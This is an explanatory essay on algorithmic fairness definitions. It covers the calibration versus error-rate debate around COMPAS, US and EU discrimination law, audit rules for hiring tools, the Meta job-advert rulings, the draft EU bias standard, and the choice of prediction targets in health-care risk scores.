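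Some defendants may be in that second position. A man from a heavily policed neighbourhood might have had a shorter arrest record, and so a lower risk score, if he had belonged to another group. Long classifies this as a different fault, where the score is calibrated for rearrest but miscalibrated for reoffending.

Long's figures also have a smaller defect. Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but an A is correct 18 times out of 20 in section 1 and only 6 times out of 10 in section 2. A student with a deserved A might prefer section 1, where an A is more credible. Different figures would fix this without removing the gap in false positive rates.

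Long's second argument concerns a programme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher base rate of rearrest than white defendants, so equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for them. Some would then lose the money while white defendants at the same risk received it. Long concludes that fairness doesn't always give us a reason to pursue equal false positive rates. The example doesn't refute the narrower claim that fairness requires them when being flagged as high risk brings a penalty.

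Long argues that a fair procedure sets its cut-off by weighing the interests at stake. Suppose that detaining someone needlessly is four times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested. Detention is worthwhile only when the risk of rearrest is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent. If needless detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, so that the ratio for them is nine to one, their cut-off should be 90 percent. This calculation doesn't use base rates. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, for instance because the harm of each needless detention may grow with the share of a community that is needlessly detained.

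### What unequal error rates indicate

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the defenders of calibration are answering the wrong question. Equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about the people scored, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to them. In one of her examples, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

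She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which seems to show how a system weighs one kind of error against the other. In Broward County this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). A court would be discriminating if it convicted Black defendants on a balance of probabilities but white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt. The unequal ratios look at first like the same double standard.

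Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because of infra-marginality. In the coin example the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor applies the same cut-off to everybody. She concludes that unequal ratios are a sign of possible unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. They are a reason to put more effort into checking the data, and to ask whether the system is compounding an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may be predicting accurately, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them.

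Hedden and Long can accept the claim about evidence, and both say something similar. Hellman's separation of belief from action is easier to challenge. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants. Judges who don't know this and detain everyone who scores 8 or more in effect apply a lower risk cut-off to Black defendants. So when a decision-maker trusts the score and uses one cut-off, a score that means different things for different groups leads to different treatment.

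Her point about compounding injustice is harder to answer, because it applies even when the data are accurate and the scores calibrated. It holds only if decision-makers have a duty not to carry forward wrongs that others committed, a duty Hedden and Long don't discuss. But that duty doesn't require equal error ratios. A parole board that accepts it has a reason to disregard childhood abuse, regardless of how doing so affects the ratio.

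### Whether calibration is a requirement

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They apply a single account of discrimination, from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, to two cases. Under this account, a practice that isn't motivated by hostility or contempt is discriminatory only if it treats people worse because of their group and many acts of that kind would leave the group worse off.

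In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that recommends films. Each film has a score, which they take to be their chance of enjoying it. A film they like is worth +1, one they dislike −1, and not watching 0, so each should watch a film whenever the chance is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches films he will probably dislike and misses others he would have enjoyed, and men as a group do worse than women.

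Equal error rates would not protect a male user of the service. Suppose it wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but men have a 10 percent chance of liking those films and women have a 40 percent chance. The average loss from each wrong recommendation is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm only when a prisoner who would not have reoffended stays in prison. The judge uses different cut-offs for men and women to make their error rates equal. The label is then not calibrated between the sexes, but men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same average harm.

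The result for the judge depends on a premise, which Loi and Heitz put in a footnote, that the harm should be averaged over only those prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose these prisoners make up 80 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men, and the judge wrongly keeps 20 percent of them in prison in each group. Averaged over all prisoners, the harm is 0.16 for women and 0.10 for men, so equal error rates leave women worse off. Loi and Heitz give the condition that would equalize this average, and show that it doesn't require calibration either.

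Long would object that the judge keeps some people in prison who pose a lower risk than others who go free, purely because of their sex. He compares people by the risk that the evidence indicates when the judge decides, whereas Loi and Heitz compare those who would in fact have stayed out of trouble. Much of the dispute between calibration and equal error rates is about which comparison matters for fairness, and neither side's examples settle it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives another reason to doubt that calibration is always necessary. In ordinary hiring, he argues, people don't think that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

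The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes another requirement, base rate tracking, which says that differences between groups' average scores must mirror differences between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he considers it necessary for fairness and thinks weak calibration is not sufficient. Weak calibration, which COMPAS has, means only that each score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every group.

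Scores can satisfy weak calibration and still exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose that in both groups, half the people with a score of 0.5 reoffend and 60 percent of those with a score of 0.9 do. In the first group, 90 percent of people have the lower score, and in the second, 90 percent have the higher one. The base rates are 51 and 59 percent, a gap of 8 points, but the average scores are 0.54 and 0.86, a gap of 32 points.

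Calibration within groups rules this out, since it makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Base rate tracking is a weaker requirement than calibration. If the predictor in room B swapped the scores, giving 0.6 to the people with 0.4 coins and 0.4 to the people with 0.6 coins, the average would still match the base rate, although every score would be wrong. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that even this weaker requirement is incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

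Eva relies on the intuition that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags go through the scanner although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people would call it unfair to screen the riskier passengers more heavily. The intuition may be sound for risk estimates but still be a poor guide to how officials should act on them.

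### Comparing only people who are alike

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) reformulates the criteria so that they can be satisfied at the same time. He proposes comparing matched members of the two groups, who differ only in group membership. He argues, according to *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues), that using matched data should shrink the trade-off between equalized odds and precision.

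For example, suppose a lender has the same base rates as before, 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. In both groups, 60 percent of applicants with irregular incomes default, compared with 10 percent of those with regular incomes. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 200 in group B have irregular incomes. The lender flags everyone with an irregular income. An analyst then draws a matched sample of 200 applicants with irregular incomes and 200 with regular incomes from each group.

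| | All of group A | All of group B | Matched A | Matched B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the matched sample, equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. The full data showed large gaps because the groups have different proportions of people with irregular incomes, whom the lender treats the same way in both groups. Matching would not remove the gaps as fully if irregular incomes predicted default better in one group than in the other.

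The proposal assumes that analysts can separate group membership from everything they match on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this for race and sex. They think being steered towards some subjects, jobs or neighbourhoods is part of what it means to belong to such a group in a given society. If employers have kept group A out of steady work, matching on income removes from the comparison the inequality its members object to. The lender still flags 320 people in group A who would have repaid, compared with 80 in group B. Beigang's approach explains where the conflict comes from, but it leaves open which characteristics should count in deciding that two applicants are alike.

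### Why the context might decide

Matching makes explicit a judgment that other definitions also need, about which people are alike. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided the idea of justice into a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", and a shifting criterion for deciding which cases are alike for a given purpose. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to the precept, but they applied different criteria. Northpointe considered defendants alike if they had the same score, while ProPublica considered them alike if they went on to behave in the same way.

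In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as democracy and social justice, inevitably cause endless disputes about their proper use. These concepts are evaluative and have several parts, so people who share one can rank its parts differently and support their rankings with real arguments. Fairness appears to be such a concept. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites a review of AI policy documents in which justice and fairness varied least across regions and cultures, although people disagree as soon as they try to say concretely what the words require. Gallie's account explains why the dispute persists, but it doesn't prove that every side is equally right, because people can keep disagreeing about a question that has a correct answer.

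Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that some of the conflict comes from applying fairness measures bluntly. He holds that the same moral principles can support both individual and group fairness, and that people often disagree about the causes of inequality. If two applicants have different grades because one went to a worse school, someone who thinks that applicant should not be disadvantaged by the school will regard the two as similar, and may favour equal selection rates for the same reason. If the grades reflect choices for which the applicants are responsible, the same principle may count against treating them as similar and against equalising selection rates.

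Selbst, boyd and colleagues, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), warned against moving a formal model from one social setting to another, a mistake they called the portability trap. Programmers like to write reusable code, but a fairness definition that suits one setting may mislead or do harm in another. In Long's cash programme, for example, the score and its error rates could exactly match those of the bail system, but a false positive would give someone money in the cash programme and send someone to jail in the bail system.

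Ben Green goes further in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). Formal fairness, as he defines it, concerns only whether the system treats people properly at the point of decision, given the data about them. Substantive fairness also concerns whether differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision will deepen it. Under this broader view, remedies can include changing the institution. A court that worries about missed hearings, for instance, could send reminders and pay for transport instead of detaining people with high scores. The error rates might remain unequal, but the errors would have much less serious consequences. Zhang similarly objects in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most prominent definitions equalize some form of accuracy and often miss the substantive point of equality.

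Hedden and Long are closer to Green here than their views on calibration might suggest. Hedden recommends looking for remedies outside the predictor, including criminal justice reform and different cut-offs for different groups. Long thinks that the fairest course is often to abolish a procedure, and that this is probably true of most pretrial detention. They differ from Green mainly over whether "fairness" should refer to the prediction and decision procedure or to the institution as a whole. As Hedden points out, the wider view has a practical limit, because a company that sells risk scores, or a local agency that uses them, usually has no power to carry out the larger reforms. Until someone carries them out, the agency has to decide which gaps in its system to accept.

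### One principle, several principles and relativism

"It depends on the context" can express three different views.

On the first view, one principle applies everywhere but leads to different definitions because the facts differ. Loi and Heitz reason this way about films and parole. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, take from Aristotle the principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. For some purposes all people count as equal, so a bottle of water costs the same whoever buys it. For others, treatment should depend on "task-specific merit", their term for whatever characteristic ought to count for the task. In the simplest case, the ratio of treatment to merit is the same for everyone, as when a tax rate rises in proportion to income.

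The second view is that there are several principles, none of which reduces to the others. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, explores many moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups. A university might owe equally prepared applicants an equal chance and also owe something to a group it used to exclude. If it can't do both, the second view implies that it wrongs some applicants to a degree even when it chooses well, and may owe them an explanation or another route to admission. On the first view, an institution that applies the principle correctly owes nothing further.

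The third view, relativism, holds that a definition is right for an institution if the institution, or the society around it, accepts it. Nobody could then choose wrongly by their own standards. The first two views allow for mistakes, since a lender might misjudge whom an error would harm or ignore a principle that applies to it. Bothmann and colleagues move some way towards relativism when they leave merit to political negotiation and say that verdicts on fairness can vary with the system of norms. Most claims that context matters don't require relativism, because people can still be wrong about what suits a given context, as doctors can be about the right dose for a patient.

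### Whether pluralism permits anything

The most serious objection to pluralism, the view that different definitions can be right in different settings, is that an institution can pick a definition it already passes and claim that its context calls for it. Northpointe could have answered ProPublica simply by saying that predictive parity is the right definition for risk assessment. With 21 definitions to choose from, an institution will often pass at least one, and some are very easy to pass. A welfare office that investigated every applicant would achieve both demographic parity and equalized odds. Long complains that pluralism only postpones the hard questions. He also warns that if failing any definition counts as bias, the word will carry no information, because virtually every predictive process is biased by some definition.

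The objection holds for an institution that gives no reason for its choice. If it does give a reason, critics can check whether it follows that reason in other cases. Suppose a court in Broward County defends its use of COMPAS by saying that a high-risk label should mean the same likelihood of reoffending for everyone. The label did mean roughly the same for Black and white defendants, but not for women and men. By its own reasoning, the court should have replaced the general score for women with Northpointe's separate test.

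The test also applies to the other side. Someone who calls COMPAS unfair solely because its false positive rates differ must also support a higher cut-off for Black defendants in Long's cash programme. They can avoid this by saying that false positives matter when they lead to jail. That answer is legitimate because it concerns what happens to people and would hold whichever group had the higher rate. An institution that chooses a definition because its system satisfies it has not given a reason of that kind. Institutions can make their sincerity easier to judge by choosing a definition and publishing their reason before they see the results.

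Consistency doesn't rule out every abuse, because the institution also describes the context. A welfare office may call an investigation a minor inconvenience, while the people it investigates lose weeks of income. If nobody challenges the description, the office can argue consistently from a false premise to the definition it wanted.

Insisting on one definition for every use would not solve this problem. Calibration, for example, leaves the institution free to choose the target, the inputs and the cut-off. A bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes, can have calibrated scores and still turn away reliable borrowers in poor districts. Under Long's approach, a court that considers a needless detention four times as bad as a mistaken release sets its cut-off at 80 percent. If it then decides that the two errors are equally bad, it lowers the cut-off to 50 percent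 without any change in calibration. Whichever definition an institution adopts, the people affected need a way to dispute its account of how the errors harm them.

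## Finding out what law and standards already fix

Discrimination law gives people one way to dispute a system that affects them, and it limits in advance which fairness definitions an organisation can choose. US hiring law starts from selection rates and has a numerical rule of thumb for them. European judges have no such number and decide case by case which differences need justification.

### The four-fifths rule

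Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group more than another without enough justification. Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rough test for disparate impact, based on the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

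If selection in the earlier two-group example means an interview, the selection rates of 50 and 32 percent give a ratio of 0.64, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the two groups have equal error rates. A tool that selected exactly the qualified applicants would do worse, because base rates of 50 and 20 percent give a ratio of 0.4. The rule is demographic parity with a tolerance, so an employer that has adopted equalized odds or predictive parity can easily break it.

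Selection rates are practical to measure in hiring because they require only a record of who applied and who got through. Employers usually can't calculate error rates, since they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

A small sample can produce a low ratio by chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and a standard significance test gives a value of at least 1.96. With 100 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 32 percent give a value of 2.6. With 50 in each group, the same rates give 1.8, which is too low to count.

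The ratio also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or rejection rates. If 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another pass a screening, the ratio of pass rates is a comfortable 0.92, but the tool rejects the second group five times as often.

A tool that fails the rule can still be lawful. The employer can argue that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and the other side can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Selection rates determine which tools need a defence, and the defence depends largely on whether the tool predicts good work. An employer may still prefer another fairness definition, but it should expect to explain the resulting selection rates.

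Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If equal error rates would require separate cut-offs for men and women, a US employer has to change the test or its recruiting instead, or accept unequal error rates.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, in force since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with a covered automated tool to publish impact ratios. The employer must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate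 with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff might cite the figure in a Title VII case. The required calculations don't cover age or disability. They also leave out error rates and precision, so readers can't tell from the published summary whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

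Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the resulting "null compliance," in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Another problem is that the city's guidance describes vendors giving an auditor historical data from several employers, and its example calculation appears to combine all of the data.

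### What pooled audits miss

Bommasani and colleagues tested how much merging can hide. They obtained records from the hiring vendor pymetrics covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 got a "do not recommend", which the researchers treated as a rejection because employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

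When the researchers pooled applicants across all positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately, excluding positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and corrected for false positives from running hundreds of tests.

| | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
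|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The affected positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

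Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a simple explanation in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. The figures only partly fit this explanation. White applicants faced adverse impact in 0.5 percent of positions, so reversals large enough to fail the rule were rare. Pooling seems mostly to have hidden the worst positions by averaging them with many that passed.

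These results are harder to dismiss because pymetrics was already trying to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers it funded had found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to prevent such gaps. The study doesn't establish why gaps appeared anyway. Perhaps the applicants differed from the sample pymetrics had used to balance a model, which would be a reason to repeat the test on real applicants.

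About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this led them to undercount the harm, which is plausible if those applicants fared like the others. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the models were valid or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, so its results may not hold for résumé screeners. It still shows that an auditor who reports an impact ratio needs to say what went into the average.

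The study also found a harm that no comparison of groups would detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got a "do not recommend" from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so models with similar weightings tended to reject the same person. In a comparison study of 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, rejections across employers were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent. Someone rejected by every employer may have no claim under discrimination law, because the pattern need not follow race, sex or age.

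### US federal policy since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. In April, he signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that were based only on disparate impact.

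But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and states have their own laws. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, says that employers using software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 positions, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the judge has allowed Workday to be treated as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In June 2026 the court was also considering claims under California law. Bana thinks the hiring firm bears the legal risk, rather than the vendor.

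Bommasani and colleagues think it is unclear how federal employment policy will develop. For now, an employer faces less risk of a federal investigation than it did in 2024 but about the same risk of a private lawsuit, so it still has reason to calculate impact ratios.

### Equality case by case in the EU

EU law makes a distinction much like the American one. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Setting a lower cut-off for women to equalize error rates could itself be direct discrimination against men.

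The legal definition of indirect discrimination sets no numerical threshold such as 0.8. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that the omission is deliberate. Judges decide in each case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence is enough, and they have often relied on common sense instead of statistics. A developer therefore can't write the legal test into a model in advance.

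"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes conditional demographic disparity as a measure that courts could use as standard evidence. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted applicants, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect.

For example, 100 women and 100 men apply to a company with two roles. For the first role, 80 women and 20 men apply, and the company accepts 20 percent of each group. For the second, 20 women and 80 men apply, and the company accepts 60 percent of each group.

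| | Women among the rejected | Women among the accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First role | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| Second role | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 0 points |
| Both roles together | 72 of 120 (60%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 25 points |

The overall disparity disappears when applicants are compared within each role. This is the reverse of the pymetrics result, where pooled figures looked acceptable and separate ones did not. An analyst who wants a single number can average the disparities within the roles, weighting each role by its number of applicants.

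Like demographic parity, the measure doesn't use the target. Its weak point is the choice of what to condition on. If the company had steered women towards the first role, separating the roles would hide the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues leave the court to decide what to condition on and how large a disparity is too large.

### The rulings on Facebook's job adverts

Two equality bodies have made such a judgment about an algorithm. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts in several countries without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93 percent of the audience for the preschool teaching advert and 6 percent of the audience for the mechanic advert (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanic advert, women were about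 0.06 times as likely as men to see it.

Meta told the French regulator that its system is designed to show adverts to the people most interested in them, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. This is also a notion of fairness, in which people are alike if they are equally likely to respond. In Wachter and colleagues' terms, Meta wanted to condition on interest.

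The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rejected this defence on 18 February 2025. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning. The Institute held that showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that the Global Witness results were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

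Conditioning on interest was questionable because of how the system estimates it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from users' clicks, so it can pick up a stereotype from them and reinforce it. This objection holds even if the system accurately predicts who will click.

France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to report how it would make job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

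Neither decision is a court judgment. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not binding, and the French body made recommendations. In Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for one of the complainants said that the adverts had also reached some age groups more than others, but that the Institute had found no age discrimination. So an uneven audience was not enough by itself to establish discrimination. The two bodies identified a disparity that Meta had to justify, and the published accounts give no ratio that would have satisfied them.

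The duty to monitor may matter more to other companies than the finding about gender. *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, separates three sources of discriminatory results. It places rules written into the code under disparate treatment, patterns learned from skewed data under disparate impact, and untested design choices under a duty to investigate, which Eboigbe calls underdeveloped. The Dutch opinion is an early example of such a duty.

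### Article 10 and the draft standard

The EU's AI Act adds duties that developers must meet even if no one has complained. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit, education, welfare and recruitment, and counts placing targeted job adverts as part of recruitment. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people concerned. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Article 10 does not specify a fairness definition or a tolerance.

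The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. A provider should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies. Equality law applies in the meantime, as Meta found.

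The standard on bias is prEN 18283, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened for public comment in October 2026. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the standard as covering concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

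Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges that bias measures cannot all be optimized at once, and leaves the choice among them to the provider. The provider must:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
2. choose a measure for each risk and justify it;
3. set the tolerances before testing;
4. record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

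A system must be shown to be acceptable, not presumed so. But providers are required to test only the data and the system's output. Testing real-world outcomes is just recommended, although Global Witness built its case by observing who saw real adverts.

The draft may change, but possibly not in response to the current comments. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, under which a draft that gets a positive result at this stage can skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 skips the vote, providers could be working to the present text for some time.

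### Whether a standard should name a definition

A standard that named one definition would be easier to enforce. Providers could not pick whichever measure suited them, buyers could compare products, and a rejected applicant would know what to ask for. The four-fifths rule has these advantages, and its simplicity let researchers apply it to hundreds of positions at once.

The first argument for prescribing a procedure comes from the impossibility results. A standard that required equal selection rates everywhere would force larger errors on some uses, and one that required equal precision would permit gaps that a court might condemn. Standards bodies also seem poorly suited to settling the matter. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that commentators see for CEN and CENELEC, which can either answer normative questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or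 seek a consensus that may be impossible because the interests involved are so far apart. Their earlier technical report, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, sets out equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates) in successive sections.

Even when a law names a measure, as New York City's does, a vendor's pooled figures can hide the positions where applicants are disadvantaged. If a law requires a procedure instead, how well it works depends on the scrutiny the procedure gets. Napolitano's main complaint about the EU approach is that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. People who are scored have no right to learn in advance which measure the provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and some can declare that their system is not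 high-risk.

It is probably better to leave the choice of definition open and fix what providers must publish. Whatever definition it adopts, every provider could report selection rates for each group and each position or use, and add error rates and precision where it can observe the outcome. A lender sees defaults only among people it lends to, and an employer sees performance only among people it hires, so some of these figures will always be missing. Outsiders could still see what the chosen definition permits, and a provider would have to defend its preferred measure to people who could also see the others.

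## Choosing a definition from the features of the decision

Where the law leaves the choice of definition open, an organisation can narrow it by asking whether the target measures what matters, whether selection helps or harms people, which mistake harms them more, whether places are limited, and who carries the burden. Researchers have built decision trees and tables that turn the answers into a recommended definition. The question about the target comes first because separation and sufficiency both depend on the target.

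### Whether the target measures what matters

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

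Checking for calibration or demographic parity would not have revealed a bias against Black patients. The score was roughly calibrated to cost, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. By demographic parity, the algorithm would have appeared to favor Black patients. They made up 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients.

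Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and more chronic conditions. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty in reaching care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated their need.

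To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from swapping patients, not from a new model. The researchers did also train new models on three targets, with smaller effects:

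| Target | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients without any fairness constraint, though the model became worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new target reduced this excess by 84 percent.

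Other organisations can make the same comparison before they commit to a target. They can list the recorded outcomes that might represent what they care about, train a simple model on each, and compare who gets selected. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares the three health care targets using only 1,024 patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the choice of target in its first stage, before any modelling starts. If every available target is poor, the organisation can use a fairness definition that doesn't depend on the target, or decide not to build the model.

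### Whether recorded differences between groups are real

Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem with cost because they also had medical records. Courts rarely have a second measure of reoffending. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a case where one group is much more likely than another to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose that 40 percent of each group reoffend, but police arrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent. A model calibrated for rearrest will give the first group higher scores, and no one could tell from the arrest records that both groups reoffend at the same rate.

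Whoever chooses a definition therefore has to assume something about the records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision ought to depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that stand in for them. A college may want to admit applicants by potential, for example, but it has only their grades and SAT scores. They describe two assumptions about the link:

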